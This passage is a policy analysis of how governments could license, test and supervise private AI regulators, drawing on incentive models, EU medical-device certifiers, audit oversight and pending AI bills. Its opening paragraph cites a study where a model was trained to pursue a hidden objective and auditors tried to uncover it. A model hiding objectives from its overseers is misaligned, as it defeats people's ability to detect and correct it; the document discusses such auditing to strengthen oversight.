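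In a similar test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. An authority should therefore give applicants the same access during testing that they would have to a client's model.

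The test also needs enough faults. Suppose the authority wants to accept regulators that find 90% of planted faults and reject those that find only 60%. If it plants ten faults and requires applicants to find nine, a weak applicant has about a 5% chance of passing, but a good one fails about a quarter of the time. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 16, the weak applicant's chance is still about 5%, while the good one fails only about 4% of the time.

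A private regulator can put its best people on the licensing test and its weakest on ordinary clients. After granting a licence, the authority should therefore pick finished evaluations at random and have someone else repeat them, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If a developer cooperates, the authority could also send the regulator a faulty model disguised as an ordinary product.

### Three ways to pay a regulator

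The results of these checks can determine what a regulator earns. Bova and colleagues used a theoretical model to find which payments would lead private regulators to invest in good testing when government cannot tell in advance which ones have.

In the model, two AI companies race to develop a new capability. A company that skips safety precautions works faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. The regulator overseeing the race is either high-quality, with a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company in the main example, or low-quality, with no chance of catching one. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Good testing is expensive, so without government money a high-quality regulator earns −1 per company and a low-quality one earns 0.

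The companies see how good the regulator is before they decide how to behave. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a high-quality regulator. Regulation most affects companies that follow the last strategy.

Government has a reason to step in when companies would be better off as a group if they all took precautions, but each gains by skipping them. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. The main example uses 60%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the risk from real AI systems.

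Now suppose that government offers 1.2 for each company. It can pay every regulator regardless of results, pay a bounty only when a regulator catches an unsafe company, or pay every regulator but take the money back from one that misses an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call the third option vigilant incentives. The table shows what a high-quality and a low-quality regulator would earn.

| How companies behave | Flat pay (high / low) | Bounty (high / low) | Vigilant pay (high / low) |
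|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

Flat pay fails because it gives both kinds of regulator the same amount, so the low-quality one stays ahead by 1. The bounty fails because conditional companies behave safely under a high-quality regulator, which then catches nobody and earns no bounties. A bounty above about 1.67 would make high-quality testing profitable while every company was unsafe, but the income would disappear once companies learned to behave safely under high-quality regulators.

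Vigilant pay rewards deterrence. Under a high-quality regulator, conditional companies are safe, so the regulator keeps its money. Under a low-quality one they are unsafe, and the regulator misses them and has to pay the money back. For high quality to be the better choice, the payment *g* must satisfy

*g* > *k* / (1 − *p*²),

where *k* is the extra cost of being high-quality and *p* is the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because the regulator has to catch both companies in the race to keep its payment. In the main example *k* is 1 and *p* is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough. If low-quality regulators caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

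Even vigilant pay has a weakness, as the table's top row shows. If companies get so used to being safe that they ignore their regulator's quality, a low-quality regulator earns more. Regulators then cut back on testing, and companies can drift back to unsafe work. In simulations where regulators and companies copied their more successful peers, vigilant pay made good regulation common but not permanent.

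In the 2024 journal version, Bova and colleagues tested several variations. Good regulation survived when bounties made up 10% of the payment and vigilant pay the rest, but it collapsed when bounties made up 20%. A large fine for regulators that failed to prevent a disaster nearly eliminated low-quality ones, except where the risk was low. But good regulators might leave the market if they could be fined for an honest mistake. Reducing the number of regulators from 50 to 10 made no difference. Reducing the number of AI companies to 10 made vigilant pay less effective, which is discouraging for a law that covers about five developers.

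Bova and colleagues also compared private regulators with a government regulator that was equally good at detection. The government regulator deterred all the unsafe behavior it should have, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was too low to justify it. Private regulators did this less because they stopped investing in tests that brought them no reward. But the basic comparison counts only the companies' own gains and losses. When Bova and colleagues added substantial harm to outsiders, slowing companies unnecessarily became a minor concern, and larger payments to regulators became worthwhile.

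### Adding client choice and imperfect supervision

These results do not settle whether competing regulators would race to the bottom. Bova and colleagues say that companies choose their regulators, but their calculations assign each group of companies to one regulator, so a lenient regulator gains no extra clients. They acknowledge in the 2024 version that the model leaves out what determines competition between regulators. They do expect companies to pay more to regulators that they think will judge them favorably.

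Related models have not closed this gap. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) adds users who decide whether to trust an AI system and allows for self-interested regulators, such as private audit firms. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) acknowledges that real companies may relocate to avoid strict rules, but does not model this.

A small change to the example shows how client choice can raise the pay needed to make strictness more profitable. Suppose client fees leave a lenient regulator with a profit of 0.5 per client and a strict one with a loss of 0.5. If each has one client, vigilant pay, *g*, must exceed 1, as before. But if leniency attracts three clients and strictness only one, the lenient regulator earns 1.5 after it has repaid all its government money. The strict regulator earns *g* − 0.5, so *g* must now exceed 2.

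Bova and colleagues also assume that the government discovers every unsafe company a regulator misses. If it discovers only a fraction *d* of them, a low-quality regulator often keeps its payment, and in the original example *g* must exceed 1/*d*. A government that finds a quarter of the missed companies would have to pay more than 4, and one that finds one in a hundred would have to pay more than 100. Improving the back-checks would likely cost less than paying that much.

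An authority could hold back part of each regulator's fee for three years and keep the money if a back-check reveals a fault that a competent regulator should have found. The penalty should be limited to such faults, because a regulator that loses money over every miss will avoid new and difficult models. The authority would have to ask whether other regulators, given the same access and time, would have found the fault.

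### Europe's medical device certifiers

The European Union has decades of experience supervising private certifiers that compete for clients. To sell most medium- and high-risk medical devices there, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organization that a national government has designated to check such devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and a certificate from any notified body allows it to sell the device throughout the EU.

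A French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), chose a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to certify its breast implants. PIP then filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) attributes the long delay in discovering the fraud to a lack of laboratory tests on the implants and to audits that PIP always knew about in advance. By the time the French authorities noticed an unusual number of ruptures and withdrew the product in 2010, up to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

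PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and nothing suggests that PIP had chosen it for leniency. But notified bodies already had the power to inspect factories without warning and hardly ever used it. When inspectors later examined 22 of them, only five had made any unannounced visits. Another 14 had contracts, terms or certificates that reserved the right to make such visits, but had never made one. A notified body that began surprise visits on its own would have given its clients a reason to move to a rival.

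In 2013, the Commission recommended that all notified bodies make unannounced visits and check samples from the production line. It also suggested comparing how much raw material a manufacturer bought with how many products it made, a check that might have exposed PIP. By April 2014, all 42 notified bodies at a meeting in Brussels had procedures for unannounced visits or were finalizing them. A regulator risks less by being strict when its competitors have to be equally strict from the same date.

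According to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017), the EU's highest court later ruled that the law at the time of the fraud gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections. An AI law should therefore require surprise checks instead of merely allowing them.

Notified bodies were also lenient when no manufacturer had deceived them. In 2012, reporters for the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with dangerous features like those of a recalled implant. Posing as the manufacturer's representatives, they found notified bodies prepared to approve it. A manufacturer willing to shop around could therefore find a certifier that would overlook serious warnings in the paperwork, though the reporters made too few approaches to show how common this was.

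National governments were responsible for supervising the notified bodies they designated. After the PIP scandal, the Commission asked them to recheck those bodies. By the end of 2012, nearly all the countries with notified bodies for high-risk devices had confirmed the bodies' designations, although at least eight had imposed corrections or limits. In 2013, teams that included experts from other countries and the Commission began joint inspections.

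Every joint inspection found between 5 and 20 problems at the notified body. In about half of the countries, some of these problems were major. The most common problems concerned proof of staff qualifications, the review of manufacturers' clinical evidence, and the sampling of technical files. Some notified bodies had to suspend or narrow their work, and one lost its designation completely. Several others stopped certifying devices in 2013 before anyone had announced a joint inspection of them.

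Outsiders seem to have either looked harder than national authorities or been more willing to report what they saw. An American state that licenses AI regulators could similarly invite inspectors from other states, especially if it recognizes certificates that those states' regulators issue. According to European Commission material, the later inspections also helped countries interpret the designation rules in the same way. But the Commission measured whether notified bodies complied with the rules, not whether patients suffered fewer injuries as a result.

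The joint inspections became compulsory, and a 2017 regulation introduced stricter requirements. The number of notified bodies fell, partly because Britain left the EU. Medical Xpress' *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013) put the number at about 80, while a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) covered all 53 designated under the newer rules. Waits were long because there were fewer certifiers and each device took more work, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for recertifying older devices to 2027 and 2028. Raising standards faster than competent regulators can expand creates pressure to relax or delay them.

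The 2017 regulation also restricts shopping between certifiers. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. If it withdraws an application before the decision, the notified body must inform the others. When it applies elsewhere, it must disclose that withdrawal and any earlier refusal.

A manufacturer that changes notified bodies needs an agreement with the new one and, where practicable, the old one. The agreement must specify when the old certificates expire, how documents will be transferred, and which production batches the old body remains responsible for. An AI law could similarly specify which versions of a model each regulator is responsible for.

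These rules cover formal applications, but a manufacturer can still ask several notified bodies about their fees, timing and general approach before applying to any. An AI developer could do the same and learn a lot about which regulator was likely to be lenient. The authority can't ban such conversations without making prices hard to compare, but it can make the conversations less valuable by ensuring that a lenient regulator risks losing money when a back-check exposes its mistakes.

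### Inspections improved company audits

Europe's joint inspections uncovered many problems, but research on American company audits is better evidence that inspecting private overseers improves their work. Companies listed on American stock exchanges hire and pay the auditors who check their accounts. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect those auditors and funded it mainly through a levy on listed companies. The law required the board to inspect audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years.

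Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audits of the procedures that companies use to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. Comparing each audit firm with itself over time, they found that it gave more clients an adverse opinion when inspectors reported more deficiencies in its work. Firms gave more of these opinions to clients that deserved them because their accounts contained misstatements, so the firms were probably not just protecting themselves. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the firms were doing more work.

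In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors outside the United States whose clients had American stock market listings. Some governments, including China's, had refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' procedures. Their clients also manipulated reported profits less. The countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the gap in audit quality appeared only after international inspections began. The prospect of an inspection seems to have made auditors more careful.

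Companies still chose and paid their auditors, although the 2002 law moved that job from managers to a committee of independent directors. So supervision can improve private oversight even when clients choose who oversees them. Neither study compared these auditors with auditors assigned by an authority, so the studies don't show how much pressure to please clients remained.

Supervision also works by driving weak firms out of the market. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. On average, these auditors were worse than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor. An AI authority with three regulators can't rely on this process for long, because two departures would leave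 a monopoly.

Regulators may also try to cheat on inspections. In 2019, the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle charges that included altering past audit work. Senior staff had obtained confidential information about which of the firm's audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, some of it from a former PCAOB employee the firm had hired. An AI authority should choose evaluations for back-checks as late as possible, tell few people, and seal the regulator's files before announcing the choice.

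### Underfunded supervision of Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor repeatedly triggered software that pushed the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft as safe, had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf.

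Boeing paid and managed its employees with certification duties, so they had less independence than a private AI regulator would have. But the FAA had to supervise them, much as a licensing authority would have to supervise private regulators. The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 people to oversee roughly 1,500 of these employees. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents with these duties said they had perceived undue pressure.

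Boeing made the software more powerful late in the plane's development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. The company later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software. Even a larger FAA office might have missed this, but a small one has to trust more of what manufacturers tell it.

Hadfield and Clark describe the FAA's oversight as "grossly underfunded" and conclude that private regulation needs a funding model that reflects its true cost. Client fees can pay for the regulators, but the authority that supervises them needs its own money and technical staff. If repeating an evaluation costs $2 million and regulators complete 40 a year, repeating one in five costs $16 million a year. A levy of $400,000 on each evaluation would cover that and bring in more money as the regulators' workload grew, whereas an annual budget from the legislature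 might stay the same while the number of models doubled.

Hadfield and Clark also worry that legislators may overreact once supervision has failed. After a serious accident, legislators may dictate the details of testing, and developers may then stop cooperating with a private regulator that no longer seems to have much authority. A government can reduce this danger by deciding in advance who will investigate an accident and what evidence would justify changing a target, a testing method or a regulator's licence.

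### Judging regulators when disasters are rare

Catastrophes are too rare for the authority to judge regulators by how many their clients cause. Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under a good regulator, and a 1 in 100 chance under a bad one. Over ten years, the good regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the bad one has a 61% chance, so the authority could learn very little from a clean record about which kind of regulator the developers had.

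The authority therefore needs proxies that it can measure more often and that should be related to catastrophic risk, such as planted faults, back-checks and minor incidents. Bova and colleagues point out that successful auditing makes incidents rarer, so supervisors may start to judge auditors on ever smaller departures from safety rules. Judging them this way is useful only if the methods that catch small problems also catch large ones.

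*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a model in which the chance of detection varies with the level of danger that evaluators test for. Giving each private regulator a single score would hide that variation. Suppose an authority tests two regulators by planting 20 faults that let users cheat a refund system and five that let them obtain instructions for making a toxin. One regulator finds 18 of the refund faults and two of the toxin faults, for a total of 20. The other finds 14 and four, for a total of 18. The second would be the better choice for preventing a catastrophe, despite its lower total.

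If a proxy affects a regulator's income, the regulator has a reason to improve its score without improving protection. If the authority always plants the same kinds of fault, regulators will learn to look for those and neglect the rest. The authority should keep the faults secret, replace them often, and base some on recently discovered attacks. It could also pay independent researchers to design faults that they expect every licensed regulator to miss.

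Publishing a ranking can create bad incentives even if the authority pays no bonus. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system that rates auditors highly for catching unsafe behavior works like a bounty. An auditor whose clients have become safer has less to report and falls in the ranking, while another can rise by exaggerating trivial faults. A better ranking would measure how often a regulator's verdicts were right, including verdicts that a model was safe.

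Developers' own "bug bounties", which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, don't have the same problem, because the developer wants to find the flaws and usually faces no penalty when someone does. Bova and colleagues think these programs could start to resemble the bounties that failed in their model if government punished developers based on the reports. An authority that wants to learn from bug reports should therefore not punish a developer over a report unless the developer ignores it.

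If no regulator or government laboratory knows how to recognize a certain danger, every regulator will miss it and their scores won't reflect the failure. The authority can't detect such a failure, because it can only compare regulators with one another and with the best known tests. It should explain this limit when it publishes the scores, so that buyers and legislators don't mistake a high score for proof that a model is safe.

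### Making revocation a believable threat

The threat of revocation weakens as a regulator grows. The American accounting profession had five giant firms until 2002, when a federal court convicted one of them, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing an investigation into Enron. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies, its clients had to find new auditors, and most of its staff lost their jobs or moved to other firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The same year, KPMG admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, but prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case if it paid $456 million and reformed. Many observers thought prosecutors were afraid of reducing the four remaining firms to three.

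An AI authority could easily face the same choice. Suppose one private regulator has 60 evaluators and oversees three leading developers, and its only rival has 40 evaluators and oversees two. If the authority closed the larger regulator, the smaller one would have to cover all five developers with 40 people, or eight per developer instead of 20. Either releases would stop for months or testing would get worse. Both the developers and the larger regulator would therefore expect the authority to back down.

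With only five clients, a cap on market share can't do much, but the authority can make it easier to replace a regulator. Most of a regulator's value lies in its staff, tools and knowledge of its clients' systems, which need not be lost when it loses its licence. The law could let the authority remove a failed regulator's managers and appoint a temporary administrator to run it until another organization took over the teams. The owners would lose their business, but most evaluators could keep working.

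Each regulator should have to plan in advance for revocation, as large banks must plan for their own failure. The plan would list its clients, unfinished tests, important staff and computing needs, and its contracts would let a successor take these over. The authority should rehearse the transfer with one client. If the rehearsal takes six months, the threat of revocation is still weak.

Lesser penalties are easier to use and reduce the need for revocation. The authority could stop a regulator from taking new clients, repeat twice as many of its evaluations at the regulator's expense, or suspend its right to test for one type of danger. The EU's joint inspectors relied mostly on corrections and partial limits, with only one complete loss of designation in the pilot program. Lesser penalties still need a deadline, because a regulator that can remain on probation indefinitely may treat the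 extra inspections as a routine business expense.

The clients of a closed regulator also need a transition period. *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, reports that seven of 41 notified bodies had each issued more than 1,000 certificates. If a notified body's certificates all became invalid on the day it lost its designation, hospitals could run short of safe devices. Under the 2017 regulation, properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the device poses no safety problem, and if another notified body takes immediate responsibility for it and promises to finish a new assessment within 12 months.

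AI models could get a similar but shorter grace period. A developer might keep existing models on sale for 90 days if the authority finds no urgent danger and a new regulator takes responsibility for them. The developer could not use the old regulator's approval to release a more capable model. The new regulator would review the most dangerous capabilities first, and the authority could withdraw any model that failed.

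In voluntary schemes, it is harder to decide how much a disqualified certifier's clients should lose. According to AI Frontiers, Dean Ball likens "private governance", his version of the idea, to bank supervision. Under his 2025 proposal, developers who choose to be certified receive protection from some lawsuits. If a certifier is disqualified, government could end its clients' protection immediately or let them keep it while they look for a new certifier.

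Ending developers' protection as soon as their certifier loses its licence would give them a strong reason to avoid weak certifiers. If the protection is worth $100 million to a developer, choosing a lenient certifier with a 10% chance of losing its licence costs the developer $10 million in expected protection. But the certifier's clients would then lobby hard against disqualification. If their lobbying cut the chance to 2%, the expected cost would fall to $2 million, and ending protection immediately would deter developers less than a milder rule that the authority was willing to use.

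As a compromise, developers that had dealt honestly with a disqualified certifier could keep their protection for 90 days but would have to pay for a complete new evaluation. A developer that had hidden evidence or pressed the certifier to change a report would lose its protection at once. Choosing a certifier carelessly would still be expensive, but the authority could disqualify one without immediately exposing all of its clients to lawsuits.

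## Checking current AI laws and bills against these conditions

Legislators have begun to write private AI regulators into law, but each text settles only some of the design questions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed IVOs. California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) directs a state agency to designate IVOs, but developers can choose whether to use them. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes a single industry body, supervised by government, that every leading developer would have to join, which would eliminate competition between regulators.

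| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | SB 813 (law) | Thomas's single body (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, if it wants an IVO at all | The law, which makes membership compulsory |
| Who pays | The developer, by implication | The developer may pay market rates | Members, through compulsory fees |
| Result-based fees | No rule for IVOs, though the bill bans them for a separate audit | Banned | No rule |
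| Switching | No rule | No rule | Impossible |
| Client concentration | No cap, but a yearly report to Congress on IVOs' independence | No cap, but IVOs report relevant funding changes | Perhaps a dozen members, none of which can leave |
| Back-checks | The authority may order repeat assessments | No rule | The supervising agency could overrule the body |
| Grounds for revocation | Misconduct, obsolete methods, or verified models that miss the target | Misconduct, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity | No licence to revoke |
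| Liability | IVOs are largely immune, developers are not | An audit is evidence but does not decide a case | No change |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | No duty to publish audit findings | Public comment on major rules |

### The federal bill lets developers choose

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect its licensing rules to stop competing verifiers from lowering their standards. Fathom praises it for licensing competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) and letting government revoke a licence when an IVO's work fails in practice. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute. AI Frontiers objects that developers would still select and pay the IVOs that judge them.

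The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer needs an IVO only if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Probably only a handful of companies meet that threshold, so if there were several IVOs, they would each depend on one or two clients. IVOs could also audit smaller developers, because the bill requires any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending to hire an outside auditor every year. This auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety plan, while an IVO judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough.

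The bill's outcome target is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition also requires the model to have contributed by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

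An IVO therefore has to estimate benefits as well as dangers. Suppose it finds a 1 in 100 chance that a model will cause $50 billion in damage, which is an expected harm of $500 million. The model passes if the IVO expects $600 million in benefits and fails if it expects $400 million. A lenient IVO could approve the model by accepting the developer's optimistic forecast of benefits, without misreporting any test results.

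Competition lowered standards in New York's car inspections where inspectors had discretion, and this target gives IVOs a lot of discretion. The bill's licensing authority, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must set minimum requirements for assessments. Those requirements could specify how IVOs estimate benefits and which tests they must run.

### IVOs would report problems but could not stop a release

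The FRONTIER Act is stricter about how an IVO reports its findings. The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the authority and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't hide a critical report or ask for changes to the final version before the authority sees it. The developer could still argue over an earlier draft, so regulations should require IVOs to send drafts to the authority too.

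If new information undermines an IVO's earlier favorable finding, the IVO must tell the authority within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Developers must give IVOs timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and a developer that refuses can be fined up to $1 million a day. The IVO's report must describe any important limit on what it could see. These rules make an IVO much less dependent on the developer's goodwill than METR was when it investigated OpenAI's agents. But they don't mention computing power, so an IVO might still need free credits from the developer it is investigating.

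The IVO can recommend corrective action but can't order a developer to delay a model. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that plan is adequate. Under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model, and only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it.

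This weakness helps by giving developers less reason to look for a lenient IVO, since even a strict one can only recommend an eight-week delay, not impose it. The bill requires the authority to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Such rules would protect the public better, but they would also make a lenient IVO more valuable to developers. The authority should therefore not make recommendations binding until it has rules on switching and a program of back-checks.

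### A strong revocation rule that needs money behind it

The FRONTIER Act requires regulations under which the authority must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified miss the target. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the model failed because the developer didn't carry out the remedy. The rule resembles vigilant incentives because it penalizes an IVO for missing danger. An IVO that softens a finding to please a client also gives up this defense if the model later fails.

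The same defense could lead IVOs to list every fault they can think of. If a report contains 80 warnings of equal weight, the IVO can point to one of them after an accident, even though nobody could have known which one mattered. The authority could prevent this by making IVOs rank their findings and by ignoring warnings that gave the developer no realistic idea of the danger.

Revocation is mandatory only after the authority finds that a model missed the target. An authority afraid to close one of its two IVOs could avoid making that finding. The bill provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks to advise on issuing and revoking licences, and their written advice would make this harder. The bill fines developers but sets no fine for IVOs, so regulations should also include milder penalties, such as a temporary ban on taking new clients.

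The authority may order a repeat assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The wording seems to let it assign the repeat to a different IVO, which would make it a real back-check. But the bill doesn't require any repeat assessments or say who pays for them. If five developers each received two reports a year, repeating a fifth of them would cost $4 million a year, for two assessments at the $2 million per evaluation used earlier.

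The only fee the bill collects for the government covers the cost of registering developers. Congress would have to fund the supervision of IVOs, as it did for the understaffed FAA office that oversaw Boeing. A levy on developers that also paid for back-checks would be a small change to the bill and probably more useful than another ground for revocation.

Courts would put little pressure on IVOs. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from nearly all claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. A plaintiff could sue only over death or serious physical injury, not property damage alone, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused the harm. Even very poor judgment would not count as willful misconduct if the IVO followed its legal obligations and the authority's guidance.

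There is a reasonable argument for some protection, because an IVO with $50 million in revenue could not pay for a $50 billion disaster, and few firms might enter the market without immunity. But with almost complete immunity, the main financial threat to an IVO is revocation. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability for negligence at, say, five years of the client's fees. If a client pays $10 million a year, the IVO would risk $50 million, which an insurer might cover after checking how carefully the IVO tests.

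The immunity does not cover developers. This is better than protecting every certified developer, because a developer that picks a careless IVO still faces lawsuits over the harm its model causes.

### What regulations could add to the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act has no rule on developers switching IVOs. Suppose an IVO reports that a model's safeguards are too weak, and the developer replaces it with an IVO known for being more lenient. The bill calls for "the IVO" to give an opinion on the developer's response, but does not specify which of the two. The authority would at least have the first report and could order another assessment. If the developer switched before the first IVO reported, the authority might never learn what that IVO would have found.

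The authority could fill much of this gap by forbidding IVOs to accept a developer that has an unresolved serious finding or that comes without the file from its previous IVO. The authority could make this rule under the licensing power the bill already gives it, though a developer might challenge the rule in court as a restriction that Congress did not authorize.

The bill bans fees that depend on the result for the yearly audits of both smaller and larger developers, but it doesn't address fees for IVOs, so a developer could offer its IVO a bonus for a clean report. The authority must write conflict-of-interest rules and could easily ban such bonuses in them.

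Limits on client concentration are harder to write. Every applicant for a licence must demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". An IVO that earns all its income from two developers would fail a strict reading of that test, which might leave no IVOs, but would pass a loose reading as long as its staff owned no shares in its clients. The authority could give new IVOs a few years to find other income and ask for multi-year contracts in the meantime. A yearly Government Accountability Office report on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs would show Congress whether this was working.

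Public reports might give developers some reason to choose a rigorous IVO. Each developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of every regular assessment report, so buyers could compare what different IVOs examined. A standard report format would make this easier. The developer makes the redactions, but federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask the authority to review them.

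Regulations probably could not take the choice of IVO away from developers, because under the bill the developer "shall retain" one. Legislators would have to amend the bill to let the authority assign IVOs, to narrow the immunity, or to create a compulsory fund to pay IVOs. Without these changes, the bill is rigorous about handling the findings that IVOs report, but it gives developers a lot of influence over whether IVOs report them.

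### The bill's future in Congress

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take it up in September and to add language on containing AI systems after the attack on Hugging Face. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

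If Congress doesn't pass this bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will have a Democratic majority, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) predicts many competing proposals. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced a separate plan on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

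How the bill treats state law may also change. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a section-by-section document that Trahan released on November 19 would let more protective state laws stand.

A single national system would prevent developers from getting certified in the most lenient state and using that certificate in other states. But if the national IVOs became lax, no state could demand a tougher audit. Letting states add requirements to a federal minimum would avoid that problem, as long as no state had to accept another's certificate. Developers would then have to pay for some duplicate testing.

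### California's IVOs are optional

SB 813 became law in a much weaker form than its early supporters wanted. AI Frontiers, which reported in August that the bill had failed, describes a version that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organization. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 does not include that protection. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1.

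SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how organizations apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and how they lose their status. No developer has to hire one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result. This bars a developer from paying more for a favorable report, but an IVO still has reason to fear that an unfavorable one will lose it next year's contract.

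The law's treatment of lawsuits could reward rigorous audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the audit to the court, but the victim's lawyers can argue that it was superficial.

Suppose a developer faces a $200 million claim and would have a 50% chance of losing without an audit. A thorough audit might reduce that chance to 30%, cutting the expected loss by $40 million, while a careless one might reduce it to 45%, cutting the expected loss by $10 million. The thorough audit is therefore worth $30 million more, and a developer that expected such claims would consider that when choosing an IVO. A shield for every certified developer would have made the two audits equally valuable. But how much a developer gains from a rigorous audit depends on whether courts can tell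 good testing from bad, which companies that buy AI have found difficult.

The grounds for suspending an IVO are weaker than the federal bill's. The agency must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and failures to follow appropriate standards. The list omits what happens to the systems the IVO assessed, but it includes conduct that raises doubts about the IVO's competence, so the agency could count a failed back-check. The agency could also test applicants with planted faults, because the law defines an IVO as an auditor with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing risk.

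Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. It doesn't have to publish what it found at any client, so buyers could learn its stated methods but not how often its findings are right. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Buyers could not tell from a registry alone, or from accreditation alone, which auditors are strict.

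Developers don't need a California IVO's approval, so they have little reason to look for a lenient one, and those with poor safeguards can go without it. This would change if insurers, customers or another law began to require IVO audits. The lack of rules on switching and client concentration would then matter. The agency could write those rules more easily now, before any IVO has large clients to protect.

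StateScoop reports that a law signed in Illinois in July requires major developers of advanced AI to undergo an outside audit every year. Because careless developers must hire auditors along with careful ones, the rules on choosing and replacing an auditor matter more in Illinois than in California.

### Connecticut and Virginia

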